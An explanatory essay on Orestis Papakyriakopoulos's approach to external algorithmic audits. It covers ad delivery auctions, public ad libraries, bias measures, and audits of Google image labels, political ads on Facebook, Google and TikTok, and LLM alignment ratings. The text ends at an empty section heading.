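# Orestis Papakyriakopoulos on Algorithmic Auditing as a Method for Accountability

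## What is an outside audit of a platform?

An algorithmic audit tests an automated system against some expectation of how it should behave. Auditors have tested hiring software, search engines and the online platforms that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. In an external audit, the auditors neither own nor run the system, and they use data or access that they obtain from outside. External auditors of a platform such as Facebook or TikTok usually work without its source code, its user records or help from its engineers.

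Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, who audits platforms in this way, first studied civil engineering at the National Technical University of Athens. He then took a master's degree in philosophy of science and technology and a doctorate in computer science, both at the Technical University of Munich, where he has been Professor of Societal Computing since 2024. In between, he was a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and an AI research scientist at Sony. The Technical University of Munich's *News and Events* page lists him as one of three general chairs of the 2025 Athens meeting of FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Several of the audits described below appeared at FAccT.

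### Who does the audit, and who pays

In social science, the word "audit" refers to a field experiment on discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that people now use it for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Companies also use it for checks that they run or pay for themselves.

A company that audits its own system can examine all of it and fix the problems it finds, but the public rarely hears about the audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, mentions Amazon as an exception. It made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women. An auditor hired by the company may also get internal access, but the company then has a say in what is published. For example, HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from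 the consultancy ORCAA. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "external" only for people who are neither employed by the company nor under contract with it. They warn that people use these labels inconsistently, since some would call a paid consultant's work a "third-party" audit.

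One system at Meta, Facebook's parent company, has had both a paid reviewer and an external audit. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to adjust its ad system so that the mix of people who see a housing ad, by gender and estimated race, is closer to the mix eligible to see it. The settlement requires a reviewer. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse for the role and pays it. Every four months Guidehouse recalculates the percentages from aggregate figures that Meta provides. It runs no test ads and gets no data on costs.

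For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead bought ads, as any customer could, and ran the same ad with and without the adjustment. The adjustment evened out the audience but raised the cost per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Even an honest reviewer in Guidehouse's position would have missed this, because nobody had supplied the cost figures.

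Outside auditors' independence also limits what they can learn. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) observe that a study of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. Reading the code might help, but they cite a review of 176 audit studies in which only one had inspected source code directly. X did publish much of its recommendation code. When Bekavac and Mayer traced it, they found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

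### Five ways to get evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is what the platform already publishes, either in a searchable archive or through an API, which lets programs request data in bulk. If the archive is fully public, anyone can check anyone else's analysis. But the platform decides what to include and how long to keep the service running. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024, as Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) recount in *Post-Post-API Age*.

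A working API can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to two test accounts during election periods. When they looked for the same posts through the companies' official research APIs, up to about half were missing.

Scraping means writing a program that visits a site's pages and saves them. It needs no permission from the company, which partly explains its popularity. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, counted 30 that used it. But scrapers carry legal risk, and they break when the site changes. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes how a Canadian team replaced CrowdTangle with a scraper for Instagram. Facebook was harder, and the team's Facebook data stop in August 2024.

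Researchers can also create fake accounts, which they call sock puppets, and record what the platform recommends to them. This gives them the most control, because if two accounts differ in a single trait and then see different videos, the trait is the likely reason. But an invented viewing history is much cruder than a real one. For example, a researcher may have an account watch only misinformation, which few people do.

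For that reason, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited 99 volunteers to install a browser extension on their own computers. Over nine days, the extension ran 88 YouTube searches about the 2020 US election and followed the "up next" recommendations from 45 chosen videos. Search results barely varied from person to person, but recommendations varied a great deal. Accounts with thin, artificial histories might well have understated the variation in recommendations. Recruiting people costs money, though, and 99 volunteers are a small sample of YouTube's users.

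Finally, a company may provide data under contract, as Facebook did in its programme for approved researchers, Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT). This data can include user records that no outsider could collect. However, the company chooses who receives it, and the recipients may be unable to check what they were given. In an earlier Facebook collaboration, Social Science One, half of the dataset turned out to be missing because of production errors. Mimizuka and colleagues use a borrowed phrase, "independence by permission", to describe this general condition.

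### How an ad reaches a person

Auditors can also buy ads and watch what happens, because anyone who can pay can become an advertiser. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, 2022) outlines the five steps of the advertising process. The details below mostly describe Facebook.

1. The advertiser submits the ad and chooses who may see it. This choice is called targeting. It can rest on age, gender or location, on an uploaded list of particular people, or on a "lookalike" audience that the platform builds by finding people similar to those on a list.
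2. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks or impressions. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.) The platform usually does the bidding on the advertiser's behalf.
3. Whenever a user opens a page with room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose target includes that user. Meta gives each ad a score: total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, for instance click.
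4. The ad with the highest total value appears on the screen. The platform also spreads the budget over time and avoids showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession. Delivery is the result of all this: the platform's selection, by algorithm and auction, of who within the target sees the ad.
5. The platform reports back to the advertiser on impressions, clicks and cost, with breakdowns by age, gender and location.

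An ad aimed at everyone can reach one group more than another. Suppose a night school advertises a bookkeeping course to all adults in a town. On the day the ad runs, 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open the app once, so the platform holds 2,000 auctions. The school bids €1 per click and has enough budget for every auction it wins. The platform predicts that 2 in 100 men and 1 in 100 women would click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 1 × 0.02 = €0.02 in an auction for a man and €0.01 in an auction for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth less than that in 600 of the men's auctions and 300 of the women's, the school's ad reaches 600 men and 300 women. Two thirds of its audience is then male, even though the school targeted all adults.

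Other causes could produce the same numbers. The platform might predict equal click rates, but the school might lose more of the auctions for women because clothing shops are bidding heavily for them that week. Or the school might have caused the difference itself by uploading a list of 1,000 men and 500 women and winning 60% of the auctions for each.

An auditor with only the delivery data sees 600 men and 300 women in every case, and cannot tell whether the imbalance came from the school's choice or the platform's. If the auditor has only the targeting data, the first two cases both show "all adults" and give no reason for suspicion. With both, the auditor can compare the audience the school asked for with the audience it got, and knows that any difference arose after targeting.

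Even then, the auditor needs an experiment to find out whether the prediction or the competition was responsible. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent a little over $8,500 on a series of experiments on Facebook. To isolate the effect of competition, they targeted identical ads at the same audience and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The people who saw the ads were over 55% men at the lowest budget and under 45% men at the highest. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, so that ads with small budgets lose the auctions for them.

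The researchers then kept the target audience the same and changed the ads' content. Bodybuilding ads went to an audience that was over 80% men, and cosmetics ads to one that was over 90% women. To test whether Facebook was just responding to who clicked, they made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the picture. Delivery still differed by gender. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and steering the ads accordingly.

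The team cautioned that its results covered its own ads, not job or housing ads in general. More recent evidence comes from a campaign that was not designed as an experiment. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search in 2024. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads went consistently more to users whom Google had labelled male. Google guesses these labels and leaves some users as "unknown", so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

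### Why platforms opened ad libraries

Everyone watching a television channel sees the same campaign ad, including journalists and the rival candidate, but an online ad is shown only to the people it targets. This became a political problem after the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016, when it emerged that Russian organisations had bought ads aimed at American voters. Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019) note in *Platform ad archives* that Facebook gave parliamentary investigators some of its ad data, but only well over a year after the events.

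In October 2017 three US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to keep public records of political ads. Within days Facebook announced that it would build such an archive voluntarily. Facebook opened its archive on 24 May 2018, and Google opened one on 15 August, as Smith (2018) announced in *Introducing a new transparency report for political ads*. Twitter opened one the same year. These searchable public archives, called ad libraries, list a platform's ads with some data on sponsor, cost and audience.

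Leathern (2018), in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, gave Facebook's reason for the archive: "increased transparency will lead to increased accountability and responsibility over time". Leerssen and colleagues read the archive as an attempt to prevent binding law, and the companies' conduct supports this reading. When Washington State imposed its own disclosure rules, Facebook and Google stopped selling political ads there. Campaigners and congressional staff told Quartz that Facebook was quietly fighting the Honest Ads Act while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly welcomed regulation.

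The early ad libraries had gaps. Minutes after Facebook announced the launch of its archive, a volunteer in a ProPublica project found a political ad that was missing from it. The archive also left out information about targeting. According to Quartz (2018), when Leathern was asked about this, he replied that the actual audience "offers more transparency than the actual intent". The night school's 600 men and 300 women show the weakness in that answer. In the 2020 US election data that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues studied, Google disclosed the demographic groups that advertisers had targeted, Facebook disclosed the groups that had seen the ads, and neither disclosed both. Meta's library has included both for ads shown in the EU since August 2023, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law of that name (DSA).

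Even complete data would not be enough to hold anyone accountable. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can report that two thirds of an audience was male but not whether that is wrong. Someone also has to be able to judge the evidence, and Leerssen and colleagues doubt that there are enough capable litigators and watchdogs to do so. Finally, the judgement has to have consequences for the company. Raji and colleagues point out that the company can otherwise ignore the audit.

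Housing ads in the United States met all three conditions, but political ads did not. The law already prohibited discrimination in housing ads, the Department of Justice could bring a case, and Meta had to change its system. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US regulation of online political advertising had stalled, which left them with no legal standard for judging what the platforms disclosed, so they had to propose their own criteria.

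## Why does Papakyriakopoulos want audits to go beyond bias scores?

A bias score measures how differently a system treats two groups of people. It might be the gap between the shares of men and women who see an ad, or between a face classifier's error rates for light and dark skin. Papakyriakopoulos calculates such scores himself, but he thinks they are of limited use until someone works out where the gap comes from and who could have prevented it. He argues that to find this out, an auditor has to study an algorithm together with the people, institutions and power relations around it, an approach researchers call sociotechnical.

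### 48,200 pictures of faces

His fullest example is an audit of Google's reverse image search as it worked in 2021. When a user uploaded a picture, Google returned a short text label along with links and similar images. In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) tested whether the labels depended on the race, gender and age of the person pictured. They submitted 24,100 photographs from UTKFace, a research dataset, once as the original picture and once as a close-up of the face. An automated browser uploaded the 48,200 images anonymously, to reduce personalisation, and saved the labels. Google returned 17,944 different labels, such as "old lady on beach" and "Italian actors over 50".

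The authors measured how varied each group's labels were using entropy, H = −Σ P(x) log P(x), where P(x) is the share of the group's labels that are x. H is zero if every picture in a group gets the same label, and it rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread. White men had the highest value, 5.9. White women and Black men had 5.6, Black women 5.5 and Asian men 4.9. The authors took this as evidence that Google treated the groups unequally, but white people were also the largest racial group in the dataset. Many labels were rare, and a group with more pictures collects more of them, so its entropy can be higher even if Google treats everyone alike.

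The gender errors are harder to explain away. When a label implied a gender, it matched the dataset's record for 98% of white men but only 88% of Asian men. For women the figure was 97% or 98% in each of the four racial groups compared. (The dataset's own records came from another algorithm, with a human checking them, so they contain some errors too.)

The authors also picked 39 adjectives and estimated how the likelihood of Google applying each one varied with age, gender and race, using white men as the baseline. Google was less likely to label women "smart" or "good" and more likely to label them "beautiful" or "hot". It was more likely to label Black people "bad" or "sad" and less likely to label them "kind". With 39 adjectives and six variables, about 12 of the 234 possible associations would pass a 5% significance test by luck. More than 60 passed, so the overall pattern is not due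 to chance, though the result for any single adjective is uncertain.

Finally, they ran the test on people at the top of the technology industry, a practice anthropologists call "studying up". They used screenshots from YouTube videos, ten for each of nine male and nine female executives, because Google would have recognised published photographs and returned only a name. "Blond" and "girl" made up 81% of the women's labels. The men's most common label was "gentleman", and one label for Jeff Bezos was "nerd". Eighteen people are too few for a general conclusion, but the authors meant this part as a provocation.

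### Do the labels show why?

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of cultural reproduction to explain the results. According to the theory, people absorb the values and hierarchies of the society they grow up in, at home and at school, and then pass them on. Bourdieu called the resulting habits and perceptions a person's habitus.

The authors treat the algorithm as if it were such a person. Its upbringing consists of the training data, the engineers' decisions and the company's aims. Users who read its labels then absorb the same hierarchy. The authors would have preferred to study Google's engineers and owners directly, but the company's secrecy made that infeasible, so they used the theory to reason back from the labels to the people responsible.

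That backward step is an assumption that the labels cannot confirm. If Google labels a young woman's photograph "hot", the word might come from a list engineers approved, websites with similar photographs, or earlier users' searches. The executives' screenshots narrow this down slightly. Google had not indexed those pictures, so it could not have copied captions attached to them, but it could still have drawn on captions of similar pictures.

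Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge that the labels may reflect past searches, but argue that designers should prevent the harm anyway. This is a better argument than the one from Bourdieu because it doesn't depend on what caused the labels. A company that can find and remove a degrading label is responsible for leaving it there, whoever first wrote it. The cause still affects how hard the repair is, since deleting a word from an approved list is much easier than correcting for millions of biased web pages.

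### When a few users supply most of the data

Users can also skew a system even when its designers have no prejudice. A year earlier, in *Political communication on social media* (2020), Papakyriakopoulos, Juan Carlos Medina Serrano and Simon Hegelich had studied "hyperactive" users, who are far more active than the average. They sorted German users' political comments and parties' posts into topics and compared who commented and who received likes. Hyperactive users became opinion leaders and influenced which topics people discussed, so the comments gave a distorted picture of public opinion.

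A recommender trained on this activity can learn its distortion. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. On a hypothetical page with 1,000 users, 950 like one post each, with 665 choosing a post about pensions and 285 a post about asylum. The other 50 like 20 asylum posts each. Asylum posts then have 1,285 of the 1,950 likes, or 66%, although only 34% of the users liked any of them.

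The effect on which posts the model treats as similar is even greater. A simple filter learns that two posts belong together when the same person likes both. The 950 ordinary users liked one post each, so they contribute no pairs. Each hyperactive user contributes 190, so all of the filter's data on which posts belong together comes from 5% of the users.

The team trained collaborative filtering and deep learning recommenders on simulated political networks. The models' recommendations differed depending on whether the team had accounted for hyperactive behaviour. The researchers then manipulated the recommendations by planting hyperactive accounts at chosen points in the network. A bias score that compares men with women, or one racial group with another, could miss these effects.

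The researchers knew the cause in the simulation because they had put it there, but they were not testing Facebook's own recommender. In the Google audit they did test Google's real system, but could not establish the cause.

More recent auditors faced the second problem on X. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined the platform's For You feed. Among the 100 accounts shown most often, 47% of post appearances came from members or supporters of the far-right party AfD, or from supporters of far-right ideology or conspiracy theories. But posts by AfD politicians tended to get more likes and retweets than other parties' posts, so a feed that promotes popular posts might produce much of this skew. The authors call the reasons for the skew "complex".

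### The case for a plain number

If theory cannot settle the cause, an auditor might do better to report only a number. The best example comes from *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), which draws a different lesson from it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, and found all three less accurate for darker-skinned women. None of the companies disputed the figures. Two years later, Gebru and other researchers tested the same systems again and found no significant differences. They could repeat the test and compare the companies because the measure was simple.

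Auditors are also easier to prove wrong when they test against a number fixed in advance than when they interpret results through a broad social theory. Google labelled Black people both "beautiful" and "ugly" more often than white people. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya read both results as a preoccupation with non-white people's appearance, and it isn't clear what result would have counted against that reading.

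Regulators also use numerical measures. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, if 10% of men pass a hiring test, at least 8% of women should. A lower rate can prompt an investigation, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

A bias score depends on which groups someone chooses to compare. Pymetrics, which sold games for screening job candidates, passed an audit that applied the four-fifths rule to one characteristic at a time. Suppose four groups of equal size take a test, and 50% of white men, white women and Black men pass, but only 35% of Black women do. Women as a whole pass at 42.5%, which is 85% of the men's rate, and Black candidates as a whole pass at 85% of the white rate. The test meets the rule on both gender and race, even though Black women pass at only 70% of everyone else's rate. The Pymetrics auditors left out such combinations of characteristics, partly because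 the relevant US regulators did not recognise them. Geiger and colleagues object that New York City and Canada, among others, prohibit discrimination based on these combinations.

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, two reasonable bias scores can conflict. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly classed Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given risk score meant the same likelihood of rearrest for any race. Both claims can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 200 defendants each, and police later rearrest 120 people in the first group and 60 in the second. The tool flags 120 people in the first group as high risk and is right about 90, and it flags 60 in the second and is right about 45, so its flags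 are correct 75% of the time in both groups. But among those never rearrested, it wrongly flagged 30 of 80 in the first group (38%) and 15 of 140 in the second (11%).

The choice between these scores depends partly on whether rearrests reflect crime or where the police patrol, which is a question about policing that more arithmetic will not settle. This is the strongest support for Papakyriakopoulos's position, and it doesn't depend on Bourdieu's ideas. It also allows auditors to use numbers, provided they explain and defend the ones they choose.

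### Audits that open a dispute

Geiger and colleagues conclude that auditors should often give up on certifying a system as fair or unfair. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between a "matter of fact" and a "matter of concern". An audit about a matter of fact is meant to settle one question for good, while an audit about a matter of concern gives people material for arguing over what the question should be. Many people learned from the COMPAS audit that courts were using such software, even though the audit settled nothing about error rates.

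Their other example is ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that alerts police to possible gunshots. The company resisted a full audit. The MacArthur Justice Center instead went through 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no reported crime. In response, a report commissioned by the company described the records as incomplete. Geiger and colleagues think the audit failed to resolve the stakeholders' concerns, but that efforts like it helped activists organise against police surveillance.

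Few audits will ever fail by this standard if an audit that cannot get the data still counts as building public accountability. However, Geiger and colleagues rate the COMPAS audit as only a partial success on this measure, because it inspired far more research on fairness metrics than efforts to hold anyone accountable.

The AI Now Institute is a US research organisation critical of the technology industry's power. Its report *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) makes the more basic objection that audits place the main burden on those with the fewest resources: researchers, and sometimes the communities that a system has harmed. Sarah Myers West of the institute has said that having under-resourced outsiders police multibillion-dollar companies is "a fairly weak foundation" for regulation. The report also warns that audits draw attention away from structural remedies, such as rules that prohibit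 a practice outright.

This criticism also applies to sociotechnical audits. The AI Now Institute welcomes their wider view but finds their benchmarks vague and their methods largely untried. It contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms used by the travel site Trivago. The inspectors in that case had a clear legal standard to apply. Such inspections usually also draw on other evidence, including testimony from executives.

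The point about resources is hard to rebut. Two researchers with an automated browser could test Google's labels but had no power to make Google change them. The point about distraction is less convincing, because audits can help people who want stronger remedies. Geiger and colleagues note that Buolamwini and Gebru's results lent credibility to later calls for government agencies to stop using facial recognition.

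### From testing systems to building them

Much of Papakyriakopoulos's recent work is about design. The Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos* page lists a 2023 paper on responsible data curation among his key publications. In 2024 he and three co-authors published a position paper, *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*. Both papers are written for people who build AI systems.

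In his work on language models, Papakyriakopoulos examines who chooses the measure. Developers often train these models on people's ratings of the models' answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

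The team then trained seven models further on different selections of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the majority's rating for each answer.

The authors conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. Averaging reduces each answer's ratings to a single number, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them all. The weakest method used only answers on which all raters agreed, but that left about one answer in seven to learn from.

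The team scored the trained models with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The study was about whose judgement should count, but its main results relied on one model's judgement. That was probably unavoidable at this scale, but auditors face the same problem when they choose a measure.

The team experimented with how to build a model rather than testing a company's product from outside. At the end, they recommend "periodic audits" of which groups dominate the training data and how developers' methods suppress minority views. An outsider could hardly carry out such an audit without the developer's rating data.

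## What could his team learn from public ad libraries?

Papakyriakopoulos first used ad libraries to study the 2019 European elections in Germany, working with Juan Carlos Medina Serrano and Simon Hegelich, his co-authors on hyperactive users. In a 2020 paper, they concluded that the major German parties did very little microtargeting (aiming ads at narrow groups of voters). But they had to infer the targeting from the region, age and gender of the people who had seen the ads. They could not tell from these audience figures alone why ads from the far-right AfD reached a different mix of people than other parties' ads did.

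Papakyriakopoulos and three Princeton colleagues, Christelle Tessono, Arvind Narayanan and Mihir Kshirsagar, tested the libraries for the 2020 US presidential election. They collected 749,556 ads from Facebook and 117,607 from Google, whose library includes YouTube, that ran in the two months before the election. They included only advertisers who had spent at least $100,000, so the data leave out small campaigns and cover about 65% of political ads on Facebook and 83% on Google.

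TikTok does not accept political ads, so the team collected 2,690,923 videos from accounts that posted about politics. The data end on 15 October 2020 because TikTok changed its internal API and the team lost access.

### Three standards for a library

No US law specifies what an ad library should contain, so the team proposed three standards. The least demanding is the platforms' own aim, which in Facebook's case is to hold advertisers, rather than Facebook itself, accountable.

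US broadcasting rules go further. A station must keep a public file of who asked to buy time for a political ad, whether the station accepted and what it charged. The Federal Communications Commission also checks that stations do not favour one candidate by charging the other more. By this standard, the public should be able to see how campaigns spend money to reach voters and whether a platform treats the campaigns equally.

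The most demanding standard would require platforms to disclose everything they know about an ad's targeting, its actual audience and how algorithms distributed or moderated it. The team argued that the public should at least get the cost, impression and targeting data that platforms already give advertisers.

### Signs of hidden targeting

In Google's library, the Biden and Trump campaigns seemed to rarely narrow their audiences by anything except location. Biden's campaign limited 3% of its ads by age and 1% by gender, and Trump's limited almost none. But the team found 1,724 Google ads in Spanish, most of which listed no demographic targeting and went to areas without large Hispanic populations. Campaigns are unlikely to show Spanish ads to random English speakers, so they probably used criteria missing from the library. Google also let political advertisers target ads by keyword, topic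 and specific website.

To look for hidden choices more systematically, the team set up four dummy ads in the platforms' ad-buying tools and recorded how many impressions each tool estimated for a given budget. This gave an expected price range for each kind of ad. The team then checked how many real ads in the library with the same description fell outside that range.

| Platform | Audience in the library entry | Real ads outside the expected range |
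|---|---|---|
| Google | All ages and genders, whole US | About 2% |
| YouTube | Women aged 25–34, Pennsylvania | 13% |
| Facebook | Women of all ages, California | 14% |
| Facebook | All ages and genders, whole US | Over 27% |

An ad outside the range may have had extra targeting that the library left out. But the team set up the dummy ads at a different time from the real campaign, and auction prices change with the competition, so it calls the test illustrative rather than definitive.

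Google's low figure doesn't mean that its library was better. Google reported cost and impressions only in wide ranges, so readers couldn't work out an ad's exact reach or its price per impression. Every ad with up to 10,000 impressions and a cost of up to $100 got the same entry. An ad with 500 impressions for $90, or $180 per thousand, therefore looked the same as one with 9,000 impressions for $5, or about $0.56 per thousand.

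The team counted an ad as plausible if its possible prices overlapped with the expected ones. An entry with possible prices from $0.56 to $180 will overlap with almost any estimate, so the share of Google ads with hidden targeting may be much higher than 2%.

### Did the campaigns pay the same price?

The team used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to compare what the Biden and Trump campaigns paid. On Facebook, Biden's campaign got more impressions per dollar than Trump's, even after the team accounted for viewers' age, gender and state. *New Study Analyzing Political Advertising on Facebook, Google, and TikTok*, a blog post about the study by Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues, gives the figures as about 27 for Biden and 18 for Trump. These match coefficients in the regression, so the gap of 9 is more meaningful than either number alone.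 On Google, Biden's campaign paid more.

At a television station, such a gap would be a matter for the Federal Communications Commission. But a station sells a time slot, while Facebook holds an auction for each impression. If Trump's campaign had uploaded a list of likely donors whom other advertisers also wanted to reach, it would have paid more even if Facebook showed no favouritism. A campaign that wants clicks may also pay more per impression than one that just wants to reach many people, and Facebook's library did not disclose an ad's goal. The authors say they could not determine the reason for the gap.

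To compare targeting with delivery, the team searched for ads that a campaign had run on both Google and Facebook, then combined Google's targeting data with Facebook's audience data. They found 35 image designs and 72 video designs, which accounted for more than 26,000 ad placements on Facebook and 7,000 on Google. They assumed that the campaign had aimed each design at the same people on both platforms.

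Biden's campaign had not targeted its YouTube videos by gender. On Facebook, men made up 45% of the audience for the same videos and women 53%, which is close to their shares of Facebook's US users. Trump's image ads had no age targeting on Google, but on Facebook 21% of their audience was aged 45–54, compared with only 7% of users by the team's figures. The team concluded that Facebook's algorithm had distributed the ads unevenly.

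However, Facebook let political campaigns use uploaded lists and lookalike audiences, which Google did not offer them. A list of middle-aged Trump supporters could have produced the same result. The 7% figure also looks too low. Together with the team's figures for ages 18–24 and 25–34, it adds up to 28%, which would leave 72% of users in the remaining age groups.

### Removed ads and labelled videos

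Google removed 13.3% of the political ads on its network, YouTube removed 4.5% and Facebook removed 1.2%. Google replaces a removed ad with a red banner, so the team could study only the removed ads it had already saved. It had not saved 451 ads before they were removed.

The platforms often removed an ad in some places and left identical copies up in others. This happened with 51% of the moderated ads on Facebook, 75% on Google and 65% on YouTube. In total, 11,549 copies stayed up. On Facebook, the remaining copies received an estimated 440 million impressions, compared with 200 million for the removed ones.

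Some of these decisions may have been correct. Facebook requires political advertisers to complete an authorisation process, so it might disable an unauthorised advertiser's ad but allow an authorised advertiser to run the same text and picture. But the libraries didn't include reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether a decision was a mistake or followed a sensible rule. The team also checked 200 removed Facebook ads by hand and found that 35 no longer had the "removed" label. These findings are strong evidence of poor disclosure, but weaker evidence that the platforms treated advertisers unfairly.

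On TikTok, the team examined a banner that linked to official information about the election. Of the 505,062 videos with at least one of the team's chosen hashtags, 243,440 (48.2%) had the banner. The hashtags also covered subjects such as abortion, guns and vaccines, so TikTok didn't necessarily miss the other videos.

The team's statistical model suggests that TikTok was mainly looking for election content. In the model, a video with no views, by a creator with no likes, had about a 1% chance of a banner if it used none of the six hashtags tested. Adding #blm raised the chance to 2%, and adding #biden raised it to 74%. But popular creators' videos were less likely to get the banner, and some users had it on only some of their election videos. TikTok did not publish a definition of "election-related" that could have explained this.

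### Evidence of bias in delivery

To show that a platform favours some political ads, an auditor has to rule out the advertiser's own choices as the cause. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, who had earlier tested bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, did this for *Ad Delivery Algorithms* by spending over $13,000 on their own political ads on Facebook, most of them copied from real campaigns. They aimed two ads at the same audience, half registered Democrats and half registered Republicans. Democrats made up 70% of the people who were shown the Democratic candidate's ad, but only 40% of those shown the Republican's.

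Price differed too. When they targeted conservative users, they paid $15.39 per thousand impressions for a liberal ad and $10.98 for a conservative one. Both ads ran at the same time from the same account.

To rule out users' reactions as the cause, the researchers again made ads that differed only to Facebook's software, as in their test with near-transparent pictures. Users saw identical ads encouraging them to register to vote, and anyone who clicked went to a government website. Facebook's software instead received a page of either Trump or Bernie Sanders campaign material. The "Sanders" ads still went more to liberals, so Facebook itself must have caused the difference.

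Real parties can also pay different prices for the same ad. In *The Cost of Reach* (2024), Votta, Dobber and colleagues worked with three Dutch parties, which ran 135 identical ads from their official accounts during the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid 9% to 11% less than the others to reach 1,000 users.

Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues recruited 30 parties in eight countries for *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, a larger study of the 2024 European elections. Ad prices differed by as much as 27% between parties in one country, but the average difference was only 4%. Accounts that had spent more in the past tended to pay more, so a price gap may have nothing to do with a party's politics. Each ad had a budget of €1 a day, and large campaigns may pay different prices.

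### What Meta's targeting data added

In February 2021, Meta gave approved researchers targeting information for 1.65 million US political ads through FORT. Meta announced the release in *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (Schiff, 2021). Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues did not use it, partly because they wanted to test what the general public could see. A May 2022 update extended the release to political ads run since August 2020 in every country where Meta's political ad disclaimers were available.

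Researchers could now see whether an advertiser had targeted a particular ad by interests, behaviours or an uploaded list, while the public got only a summary for each Facebook page. Meta was still holding advertisers accountable rather than itself. Meta's Jeff King told reporters that the new data was about "an advertiser strategy" and not about how Facebook had delivered an ad, according to Malay Mail (2022).

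*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) used the new data to study 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election and found that 72.3% of them used targeting beyond age, gender and location. The demographic figures in the public library would not have revealed this targeting. The result does not contradict the 2020 paper's finding of little microtargeting, since the election was different and many parties just excluded some groups from a broad audience.

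The AfD's ads reached about 13% more men than the party had targeted, while the Greens' ads reached 5% more women. Facebook's algorithm may well have contributed to these gaps. But the researchers could compare targeting with delivery only for age and gender, so the interests the parties targeted might also explain part of the difference.

The AfD got an average of 203 impressions per euro and the Greens 36. The researchers trained a model on targeting, demographics and other features of each ad, but it explained only 40% of the variation. The rest might be due to the algorithm, but some is probably noise, because Meta gave spending and impressions in ranges and the team had to use the midpoints.

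The authors suggest that the algorithm may favour populist parties, and say the gap between predicted and actual reach was particularly wide for the AfD. Their figures do not support this well. The AfD got 2.8 more impressions per euro than predicted, while the FDP, a liberal party, got 12.8 more. The model also used the party's name to make its predictions, so those predictions could already have included most of any advantage a party had.

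In a later study with a larger sample, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) examined more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, none of them targeted by gender. Men's share of the audience minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties, after accounting for content, competition and the ages targeted. That difference is smaller than it may seem, because it is equivalent to an audience going from 54% to about 57% male. The study is observational, so it can't rule out other causes, such as parties uploading lists of mostly male supporters.

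### The 2022 recommendations and the libraries in 2026

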